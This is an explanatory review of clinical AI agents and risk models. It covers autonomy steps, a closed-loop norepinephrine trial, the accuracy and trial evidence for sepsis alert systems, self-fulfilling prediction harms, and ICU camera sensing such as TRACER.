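# Clinical AI agents in homes, intensive care units and operating rooms

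## What clinical AI agents are and how they differ from risk scores

A clinical AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about a patient over time, chooses among possible actions, and uses software tools or medical devices to carry those actions out or propose them to staff. A predictive model, an older kind of clinical AI, only outputs the probability of an event, such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI devices that regulators have approved for intensive care. Nearly all of them read a scan or a heart tracing, or predict a complication, and leave people to decide what to do and carry it out.

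The care of a woman who has just had heart surgery illustrates how agents differ from risk scores. She lies sedated in an intensive care unit (ICU), where a catheter in her wrist continuously measures her blood pressure, which is falling. Her doctors want her mean arterial pressure, roughly the average over a heartbeat, to stay between 65 and 75 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Below that range, her kidneys, brain and heart may get too little blood, and above it, she may bleed more into her chest. A pump gives her norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and the pump's rate needs constant adjustment. Six steps of autonomy describe how much of this work a system takes over.

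| Autonomy step | What the system does for her | What the staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Displays her risk of low blood pressure on a screen | Notice the number, interpret it, decide, set the pump |
| Alert | Flashes or sounds when the risk passes a threshold | Interpret the alert, decide, set the pump |
| Recommend | Proposes a specific change, such as a higher drug rate | Accept or reject the proposal, set the pump |
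| Act after approval | Prepares the new rate and sends it to the pump once a nurse confirms | Confirm every change |
| Act under supervision | Changes the rate by itself to hold a target that the doctors set | Watch, and take over if something looks wrong |
| Act alone | Changes the rate with nobody assigned to watch | Come if the system calls |

Most approved products sit near the top of this table. The Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index, one of the devices that Freyer and colleagues list, predicts low blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. Sepsis scores can occupy either of the first two steps: *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* describes them as dashboard indicators in some hospitals and as pop-ups that staff must acknowledge in others. (How many of those pop-ups are correct matters a great deal to the people who have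 to click on them.)

*Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion* (Desebbe, Rinehart and Van der Linden, 2022) reports a trial in Lyon that put patients much like this woman on the fifth step. The trial randomised 40 people having heart surgery, 37 of whom went through the two-hour protocol afterwards. ICU nurses adjusted the norepinephrine for 17 patients. For the other 20, a program on a laptop read the blood pressure from the bedside monitor and reset a syringe pump to keep it near 70 mm Hg. The program changed the rate a median of 581 times, compared with 13 for the nurses, who had two or three patients each. Patients on the program spent 1.4% of the time below 65 mm Hg, compared with 12.5% for the nurses' patients, on about the same total dose.

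Clinicians could override the program at any moment and never did. An investigator who knew the system well stayed in the unit for every patient it treated, and three of the authors had invented it, so the trial is poor evidence about how the pump would perform unsupervised. The trial also found no difference in complications or length of stay, but it was so small and short that it was unlikely to detect one. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled six such trials with 215 patients and found steadier blood pressure, but again no demonstrated benefit to patients.

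The Lyon patients had a second system at the bedside, which recommended when to give 100 ml of fluid. One patient can therefore have software on two different steps at once, so it makes more sense to assign a step to each function than to a whole machine. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* goes further and argues that a single autonomy label hides differences in what a system can sense, recommend and execute, and in who holds authority over it.

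Other scales divide the range differently. Surgical robotics has its own scale. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, use three levels and judge that no current medical agent fully reaches the highest. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* marks the level at which a system first acts on the clinical environment instead of informing it. In the table, the dividing line falls between recommending and acting after approval. A US Food and Drug Administration discussion paper on generative AI devices similarly ties risk to how far a device directs or takes an action and to the consequences of an error, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026).

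### The cycle of observing and acting

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a system that repeatedly gathers context, takes action and observes the outcome. In medicine, it helps to split gathering context into two steps, because collecting measurements from a patient and working out what is wrong with her are separate jobs that fail in different ways. A clinical agent then observes the patient, estimates her state, chooses an action, carries it out and observes her again.

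Zhu and colleagues put the estimate at the centre of their definition, which they wrote mainly for agents that work with medical images. An agent never sees the patient's underlying condition. It sees images, earlier reports and the output of its tools, all of them indirect and incomplete, and has to maintain an estimate of the true state and revise it as evidence arrives. In the usual notation, if oₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ the action and bₜ the estimate, then

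bₜ = U(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) and aₜ = π(bₜ).

The function U updates the old estimate with the last action and the new observation. The function π, called the policy, is the programmed or learned rule the system uses to choose an action. A predictive model only computes a probability, p = f(oₜ), and has neither U nor π.

Suppose the woman's blood pressure drops from 70 to 62. Her blood vessels may have relaxed, which calls for more norepinephrine. She may be bleeding, which calls for blood and perhaps her surgeon. Or her heart may be failing. The catheter gives the same reading in all three cases, so a policy that sets the drug rate from that reading alone will respond to them identically.

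A closed-loop system measures the effect of its last action and uses that measurement to choose the next. The Lyon controller is a clear example, since it acts on the patient's circulation and then measures how the circulation responds.

### What changes when output becomes action

A nurse can catch a wrong risk score before it affects care. For example, she may look at the patient, see that the catheter has kinked, and ignore the score. When an agent sets a pump rate, no nurse checks it before it changes what enters the patient's bloodstream. In Lyon the pump received a new rate about every 13 seconds, too often for a person to approve each one. At that speed, a person can realistically supervise only the target, the equipment and the general trend.

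An agent that acts also changes the data. Under closed-loop control, the woman's blood pressure may read 70 because she is well or because the pump has tripled her dose in half an hour. Desebbe and colleagues warn that a rapid rise in the drug requirement can signal blood loss or a failing heart, and that staff may miss it because the controller keeps the pressure on target. They compare this risk to the one pilots face with an autopilot. The warning sign now appears in the infusion rate, but the nurse is used to watching the pressure, and the alarms are probably still tied to it too. Risk scores can also change the data, though more slowly and through human decisions. If an alert is correct and staff treat the patient in time, the predicted event never happens and the alert looks false in the record.

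Whether small errors build up depends on where they enter the loop. Feedback is good at correcting a badly chosen dose, because the next reading shows that the pressure has overshot and the controller backs off. But it cannot correct a bad measurement, so if the sensor reads 6 mm Hg too high, a controller with a target of 70 will hold the true pressure at 64 for as long as it runs. That is low enough to count as hypotension under the Lyon trial's definition, yet every reading will appear on target.

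Agents that reason through many steps in text have a version of the same weakness. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one misread laboratory value can pass unnoticed into a wrong list of possible diagnoses and then into a harmful recommendation. If errors are independent and nothing catches them, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only about 67% of the time. That assumption is pessimistic because an agent can check its work, but rechecking helps little if it relies on the same misread value.

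### From patient records to agents

Computerised decision support began with rules that experts wrote by hand. Statistical and machine-learning models followed, trained on hospitals' electronic health records, which contain vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and notes. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which computes its score inside the record system. These models can use only what a device recorded or a person typed in, and that often leaves out things such as whether a patient has been writhing in bed since midnight.

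In *Illuminating the dark spaces of healthcare with ambient intelligence*, a review in *Nature*, Haque, Milstein and Li (2020) define ambient intelligence as physical spaces that are sensitive and responsive to the presence of people. These spaces rely on ambient sensing, the collection of data through cameras, radar, microphones or other sensors built into a room. Haque and colleagues expected early uses in ICUs and operating rooms, and also saw a role in homes, where sensors might help older people live independently for longer.

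Stanford HAI's *Smarter Hospitals* (2020), the university's own account of the review, describes what the researchers had in mind. Milstein cited a count of 600 bedside actions per patient per day in a neonatal ICU, more than even a conscientious team could be expected to perform without error. In one experiment, infrared depth sensors checked whether people cleaned their hands before entering a room, and a tablet by the door turned from green to red if they had not. A thermal sensor above a bed could detect twitching, and sensors at home could show that a frail person had begun to move more slowly or skip meals. Nearly all of this falls within the first two autonomy steps. At the time, the group was avoiding high-definition video to protect privacy.

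By August 2021, cameras in two Stanford ICUs were recording patients at 1920×1080 pixels. Durante, Tang and colleagues (2026), including Milstein and Li, used the recordings as the basis for TRACER, a system built from general-purpose language and vision models that need no training on the hospital's data. One model labels each minute of video, another condenses each hour into a report, and a third, the agent, answers questions about the patient's stay. For each question, the agent can read the reports, search the timeline, re-examine a stretch of video or query the health record, up to 25 times in total. The best version answered 76.9% of 144 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. The questions covered only two patients' stays, and the agent answered them retrospectively, with no effect on anyone's care. TRACER still shows how fast the field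 is moving, since Freyer and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no studies of agentic systems in intensive care existed.

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, call the move from prediction to agents a qualitative shift. They describe an agent by four components: planning, which breaks a clinical goal into steps; action, which uses tools to carry them out; reflection, which evaluates the results; and memory, which retains context over time. Their agents have limited autonomy. For example, one that follows a patient after surgery may fetch laboratory results and assess trends on its own, but must consult a clinician before it adjusts a dose or orders a scan. Dinc and Ardic present their clinical cases as illustrations, not as systems in use, and say that no controlled trial has tested their four-part scheme.

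The shift may be less sharp than they suggest, because acting on a patient and measuring the result is not new. The oldest trial that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pooled, from 2008, tested a closed loop that weaned patients with septic shock off norepinephrine. Language and vision models broaden the evidence a system can take in and the tools it can use. So far, this breadth and the ability to act on a patient are mostly found in different systems. The Lyon controller adjusted a powerful drug every few seconds based on a blood pressure reading, while TRACER draws on days of video and a full drug history but takes no action. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* also describes current agentic deployments as substantially supervised by people. Harder questions arise when a system with this breadth also controls a drug pump.

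### Intensive care, the operating room and the home

In an ICU, trained staff are close by and data are plentiful; the Lyon monitors logged blood pressure every 20 seconds. Staff attention is scarce, since one nurse covers several patients. Harm develops over minutes to hours, and even brief spells of low blood pressure are associated with kidney and heart injury. Many of the actions are partly reversible. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes of stopping the pump, but an injured kidney may not recover. Because a nurse is available, a system that fails or whose output becomes uncertain can enter a safe fallback state, such as holding the last dose and calling the nurse.

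An operating room has more people per patient, including a surgeon and an anaesthetist whose only job is to care for that patient. But harm can occur within a second, and a cut cannot be undone. The risk still depends on the action. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (2026) describes language-model agents that let surgeons control equipment by speech, because their sterile hands cannot touch the panels. If such a system misinterprets a request about the lights, someone repeats it. But the patient may be burned if the system selects the wrong mode on an electrosurgical unit, which cuts and seals tissue with electric current, and the surgeon does not notice.

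*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, regardless of who authorises it. A surgeon's approval makes a wrong cut less likely, but the cut is just as hard to reverse. This is a good reason to place checkpoints before irreversible actions instead of setting one level of autonomy for the whole operating room.

At home there is often no clinician, and the system has less data. Much of the harm builds over days or weeks, as when someone gradually stops eating, though a fall can become dangerous within an hour. Most of a home system's actions are only messages to the patient, a relative or a remote clinician. But the difference in autonomy between recommending and acting is smaller at home than in an ICU, where a professional can reject a recommendation. At home, the recommendation may go to a tired spouse who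 has no means of judging it and simply follows it. The fallback is also weaker, because a call for help may go unanswered.

Evidence from one of these places is therefore a poor guide to another. Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that a clinical AI's competence depends on the condition, the phase of care, the setting, the task and several other dimensions, and that validation at one combination provides minimal evidence about the rest. Their argument is conceptual, and "minimal" may be too strong for similar cases, such as two ICUs with the same pumps and similar patients. It seems about right for settings as different as an ICU bed with an expert beside it and a bedroom where nobody is awake.

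## Risk prediction from patient records, and the step from alert to treatment

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive AI through the health record in 2024, up from 66% the year before. About half of the hospitals answered the national survey behind these figures, and the researchers weighted the replies to correct for non-response. Hospitals in a larger system were much more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones (86% against 37%). So were customers of the leading record vendor (90% against 50%), probably because the vendor supplies ready-made models. The survey's definition includes billing and scheduling, but about nine in ten of the hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict risks for inpatients,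 and 45% used it to recommend treatments. The American Hospital Association (2026), which runs the survey, has kept the AI questions in its latest round, and the current share is probably higher than 71%.

### Building a sepsis model

A developer first has to decide what the model should predict. This is hard for sepsis because no single test detects it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at four US health systems. They needed a definition that a computer could apply to records, so they used the Sepsis-3 consensus criteria, under which a patient has sepsis if suspected infection and organ dysfunction appear close together. Suspected infection means that staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, starting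 around the time of the order. Organ dysfunction means a rise of two or more points on a standard score of organ function, between 48 hours before the suspicion and 24 hours after it.

Half of this definition describes what clinicians did. If they neither suspect nor treat a patient's sepsis, she does not count as a case, so a model's alert for her is counted as a false positive.

The developer also has to choose a time window. The Epic model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high score can count as correct if sepsis follows within four hours, within twelve, or at any point in the stay. With a longer window, a larger share of the high scores counts as correct, but each one is less useful to a nurse deciding what to do now. The developer must exclude scores from after the onset of sepsis, because recognising a patient whom doctors are already treating is easy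 and doesn't help anyone.

The inputs to version 2 include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, drugs and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Training searches for the combination of inputs that best separates past patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. Version 1 was a penalised regression, essentially a weighted sum with fixed weights, trained with a penalty on large weights. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by earlier trees. Hospitals can tune version 2 on their own past patients.

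Finally, a hospital has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of septic patients required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it expected, or give its staff too many alerts to handle. Chang and colleagues report that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked at least some of their models for accuracy. The rest had not or did not know whether they had.

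### The arithmetic of alerts

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. To judge how likely an alert is to be right, a nurse needs a third measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends heavily on how common the condition is.

Take 1,000 patients, 5% of whom will develop sepsis, and a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 50 patients with sepsis, the model flags 40. Of the 950 without it, the model wrongly flags 10%, or 95. Staff receive 135 alerts, and 40 of them, about 30%, are right. In general,

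positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

If only 1% of the patients develop sepsis, the same model produces 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the share of alerts that are correct falls to about 7%.

In this example, the model scores each patient only once. Real systems score the same patient repeatedly, so even a low false alarm rate per reading can produce many false alarms in a day. A monitor that checks a room every minute makes 1,440 checks in 24 hours. If 1% of them raise a false alarm, that room produces about 14 false alarms a day, and a unit with 20 such rooms produces nearly 290. False alarms tend to come in runs, so silencing repeats will reduce their number, but someone still has to check each run.

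Published accuracy can differ several-fold depending on what researchers count. Wong and colleagues set the threshold for 60% sensitivity and found that 13% to 26% of sepsis alerts were correct when they counted each hospital stay once. When they counted every score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 2% to 4% were correct. Staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 of these scores to find one correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were false.

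### The Epic model and TREWS

Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published much about its accuracy. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers published an external validation, which tests a model on patients whose data the developer did not use. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations. According to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Those figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of them and missed 44, and it would also have flagged about 159 patients who did not have sepsis.

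The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in other external validations of version 1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

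One problem was that version 1 used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects infection already, and the order also helps to define the outcome. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it used data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, because it had largely learned to detect the doctor's suspicion. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

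Those numbers do not apply to the current version, version 2. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same patients, across 227,091 hospital encounters at four sites. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When they counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, culture or lactate order, version 2's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1.

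Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count available, because Version 2 gives no reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the sensitivity there drops from 60% to about 42%.

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins, has a much better reputation, mainly because of a prospective study by Adams and colleagues (2022). The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and Adams and colleagues analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

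All of those 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt confirmation with late or absent confirmation. It cannot show how many patients would have died in the same hospitals without TREWS. The study also did not randomise how clinicians responded, so the groups may differ in other ways. Doctors who confirmed an alert within three hours may have worked on better-staffed wards or seen more textbook cases, while the slower group may have included more patients who were hard to diagnose. Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only if the patient record captures them.

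The effect is also large enough to be somewhat suspicious. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites an estimate that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. At that rate, treatment would have to start four to five hours sooner to reduce mortality by 18.7%. The 4% estimate is observational and may be too low, and prompt confirmation may improve care in ways other than speed. But some of the reduction probably reflects which patients and wards got the prompt response. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, and credits much of the success to the nurses and intensivists who helped design the system. Their involvement may well have mattered, but a comparison between two products that differ in nearly every way can't establish that.

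### What randomised trials have found

Most trials still do not measure what happens to patients. Only three of the 11 studies in a 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention in Emergency Care*, assessed clinical outcomes as well as diagnostic accuracy.

The most consistent result is faster antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised studies in emergency departments. In one, of 598 patients with sepsis, a pharmacist also received the alert, and the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5). In the other, at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to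 68.4%, though the median time fell by only four minutes.

A trial of 598 patients is far too small to detect the drop in deaths from treating sepsis 42 minutes sooner. If the 4% estimate is right and 10% of septic patients die, treating everyone that much sooner would save about three lives per 1,000 patients.

Two much larger trials did find fewer deaths. The SCREEN trial, published in December 2024, covered about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Its alert fired when a patient met at least two of the three criteria of a bedside score called qSOFA (fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state), and did not use machine learning. The trial used a stepped-wedge design: the software calculated alerts on every ward from the start but hid them from staff, and every two months five more wards, in random order, began to see them. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic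 sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards (10 December 2024)* (2024) reports that in-hospital mortality within 90 days was significantly lower with the alerts visible. A weakness of this design is that more wards have alerts in the later months, so anything else that changes over time can be confused with the effect of the alerts. The trial ran through the pandemic, and some wards took COVID-19 patients, according to its statistical analysis plan.

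The CONCERN trial, published in 2025, tested a machine-learning model on 74 units in two US health systems. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the model and 0.95% on the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Liu's summary on the website JournalFeed gives a hazard ratio of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), so the risk of death at any given moment was about a third lower. A later correction changed the ratio for length of stay from 0.91 to 0.96, a much smaller reduction.

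CONCERN is a counterexample to the criticism of Epic's first model because it detects clinicians' suspicion on purpose. It uses what nurses write and the pattern in which they write it, since a worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and leave more comments. It then shows the whole team a green, yellow or red indicator. This would be pointless if only the worried nurse saw it, but it can be useful if the doctor responsible for the patient didn't know about the concern. Whether a prediction adds anything depends on who receives it and what they already knew, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

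Together, the trials do not yet show whether predictive alerts save lives. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials from outside intensive care. Compared with standard care, the odds ratio for death was 1.22 with predictive models (95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31) and 0.91 with rule-based alerts (0.35 to 2.30). Both intervals are compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm, and the reviewers rated their confidence as very low.

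The main mortality analysis included neither SCREEN nor CONCERN, so it does not refute them. SCREEN followed deaths for too long to fit the definition, and CONCERN mixed ordinary wards with ICUs. The analysis rested on six trials with 13,716 observations, fewer than a quarter of the patient stays in CONCERN alone. When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN, the estimate for rule-based alerts narrowed to 0.86 (0.53 to 1.41), which is still inconclusive for the class as a whole. The most defensible position at the end of 2026 is that some alert systems probably reduce deaths in the hospitals that tested them, but nobody can yet predict from a model's accuracy which ones will. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for a Korean stepped-wedge trial that should provide more evidence. Some of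 its authors are from the company VUNO.

### From an alert to a treatment

An alert helps a patient only if it changes her treatment. It has to be correct and arrive before the staff recognize the problem themselves, someone has to act on it, and the earlier treatment has to help. Each requirement reduces the number of patients who benefit. Suppose that, of the 40 septic patients correctly flagged in the example above, the staff already suspected sepsis in 20 and act on the alert for 10 of the others. The alert then changes care for 10 patients out of 1,000, and most of those 10 would have survived anyway.

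Hospitals differ in how they get from alert to treatment. According to NEJM Journal Watch, alerts in SCREEN went to the patient's nurse and physician, who were trained to respond and were expected to acknowledge the alert and document what they did. CONCERN showed a colour on a display. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, a high score on the Epic Deterioration Index automatically notifies a rapid response team, a group of clinicians who come to the bedside when a patient worsens.

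Results for the New Jersey system came out in July 2026. Callahan (2026), for News 12, reports that among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, the death rate fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* adds that the share of high-risk patients' stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, so the alerts changed what staff did. Despite that headline, a before-and-after comparison can't establish that the system caused the fall in deaths, because staffing, treatments and the mix of patients also change over time. The headline's 18% is also a reduction in the adjusted odds of death. In Rutgers Health's announcement, the researchers attribute the benefit to the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and response teams, so a hospital that bought only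 the software would have no particular reason to expect the same result.

Following care guidelines more closely does not guarantee better outcomes for patients either. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) randomised physicians to receive feedback from a language model on how well they followed a federal checklist for sepsis care. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but Clinical Trials Arena reports no significant effect on ICU admissions or deaths within 30 days. The trial had 301 patients, so it could have missed a real benefit.

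### How an accurate model can cause harm

Health records show what happened to patients under the care they received, so a model trained on them can underestimate the risk of leaving a patient untreated. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results would die without treatment. Doctors recognize the pattern and treat all 100 at once, and 8 die. A model trained on these records will predict an 8% risk of death for the next such patient, which is accurate as long as doctors keep treating these patients at once. But if a doctor holds off on treatment because the predicted risk is only 8%, the patient's risk becomes 40%.

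van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, put this in notation. Let X be what the model knows about a patient, Y₁ the outcome if she receives a treatment and Y₀ the outcome if she does not. The hospital's past rule for giving the treatment is π₀. A model trained on past records learns

p₀(Y = 1 | X) = the average of p(Y_T = 1 | X) over the treatments T that π₀ assigned.

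A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient with characteristics X needs to compare the probability of the outcome with treatment, p(Y₁ = 1 | X), with the probability without it, p(Y₀ = 1 | X). If the hospital treated everyone like this patient, its records contain no information about the probability without treatment, however many patients they cover.

Acting on the forecast can then make it come true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of palliative radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital that has been giving it to everyone decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them get low survival predictions and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to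 radiotherapy. Some invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind, show the effect.

| | Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | After: only predicted long survivors get it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 105 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The new rule has caused 25 deaths, but the model ranks patients better than before, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the launch had gone well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if a group of patients does worse under the new rule than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that a model can be both, even if it was accurate on past data.

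An alert's AUROC also sometimes falls because the alert helps patients. Suppose an alert separates 200 patients into 100 at high risk, 30 of whom would die, and 100 at low risk, 5 of whom would die. Its AUROC is 0.72. If the alert leads staff to give the high-risk group an effective treatment they would not otherwise have received, and only 10 of them die, the AUROC falls to 0.59. The hospital might then withdraw the model for poor performance, even though its alerts had prevented 20 deaths.

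It is less clear how far this applies to sepsis alerts. The proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that treatment now depends only on the score. Real doctors treat some patients and not others, and they overrule scores. The theory also implies that a model will not be self-fulfilling if a high score prompts a treatment that helps everyone who gets it. The danger is greatest where a forecast of a poor outcome leads staff to withhold care, such as a scarce ventilator or a treatment that seems futile. An alert could still be self-fulfilling for a subgroup whom the treatment harms. For example, a patient with heart failure may get worse because an alert prompted staff to give her a lot of fluid, and her decline would then count as a correct prediction.

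Sepsis models have a more mundane version of the problem because the outcome is defined partly by what doctors order. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count towards recording the patient as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy of version 2. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch. This is reassuring, but version 1 had already been prompting the same orders for years. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

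van Amsterdam and colleagues also have a result about calibration, the property that of the patients whom a model gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. Hospitals usually want a model to stay well calibrated after launch. But in their setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, then it has changed nobody's outcome, and it was useless for making decisions. Good calibration after launch may therefore mean only that staff ignore the model. To find out whether it helps, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without it, as SCREEN and CONCERN did.

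Proposing a treatment is harder for software than warning that a patient is at risk. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) developed machine-learning models for this next step in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*. A model that imitates doctors can learn from their past choices, but one meant to improve on those choices, such as a learned dosing policy, has to estimate what would have happened if the patients in the records had received different treatments.

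## Cameras and sensors in hospital rooms

ICU staff typically chart their observations once an hour at most, as Durante and colleagues note, so the health record misses much of what patients do in between. Cameras and other sensors can fill some of these gaps. Researchers use them to study how patients behave over days, and a growing number of hospitals use them to warn nurses that a patient may fall.

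### What each sensor captures

| Sensor | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Posture, faces, objects, and who else is in the room | Anything in the dark, behind a curtain or under a blanket |
| Depth camera | The distance to each point in view, which gives a 3D outline of the body | Colour, most facial expressions, anything behind an obstacle |
| Thermal camera | Body heat, even in the dark | Most objects at room temperature |
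| Lidar | Distance, from the time laser pulses take to return | Fine detail, anything behind an obstacle |
| Radar | Movement, including in the dark and under a blanket | What the patient is holding, and usually who is moving |
| Pressure or vibration sensor in the bed | Whether the patient is lying, sitting or gone | Everything after she leaves the bed |
| Microphone | Speech, coughing, cries for help | Anything silent, such as a quiet attempt to stand |
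| Wearable motion sensor | Acceleration and rotation of one part of the body | The surroundings, and everything after the patient takes it off |

A sensor that captures less detail protects privacy better, but staff learn less from it. Radar can detect that a patient is getting up, while a colour camera can also show that her foot is caught in an infusion line. The Center for Health Design's *Automated Fall Detection with Quality in Hospital Rooms* (2015) summarises an early study that used Microsoft's Kinect, a depth camera made for video games, because its ghostlike images show a fall but little of the person. A Swedish project uses ceiling sensors that emit electromagnetic waves and record neither video nor sound. According to its protocol, *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals*, the software looks for set patterns, such as an attempt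 to leave the bed, and sends an alert to a phone app.

*Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* warns that thermal cameras offer limited privacy because people and their activities remain identifiable in the images. Most hospital studies of fall detection use simpler devices than cameras. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* found that the most common were single motion sensors, usually worn on the trunk or lower back, and pressure sensors in mattresses or chairs.

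### From trained detectors to TRACER

Researchers built the earlier ICU systems to track particular movements. Durante and colleagues describe depth sensors and accelerometers that measured mobility in 2017, a 2019 model that detected when patients were up and moving, and a 2025 model that covered 40 activities. To train such systems, people had to label recordings of real patients, and the resulting models recognised only the labelled behaviours. The models were also hard to share with other hospitals because developers had trained them on protected health data.

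TRACER, which the Stanford team released in October 2026, replaces this training with written instructions to general-purpose models. The recordings come from eight ICU rooms, each with two cameras fixed in the corners. The software cuts the video into one-minute clips, keeps one frame per second, and gives the 60 frames to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model outputs "yes", "no" or "unable to identify" for each of 15 actions, including grabbing medical equipment, turning the head, gesturing, and exchanging an object with another person. It also writes a caption of one or two sentences. TRACER analyses each camera's video separately and counts an action as present if either view shows it.

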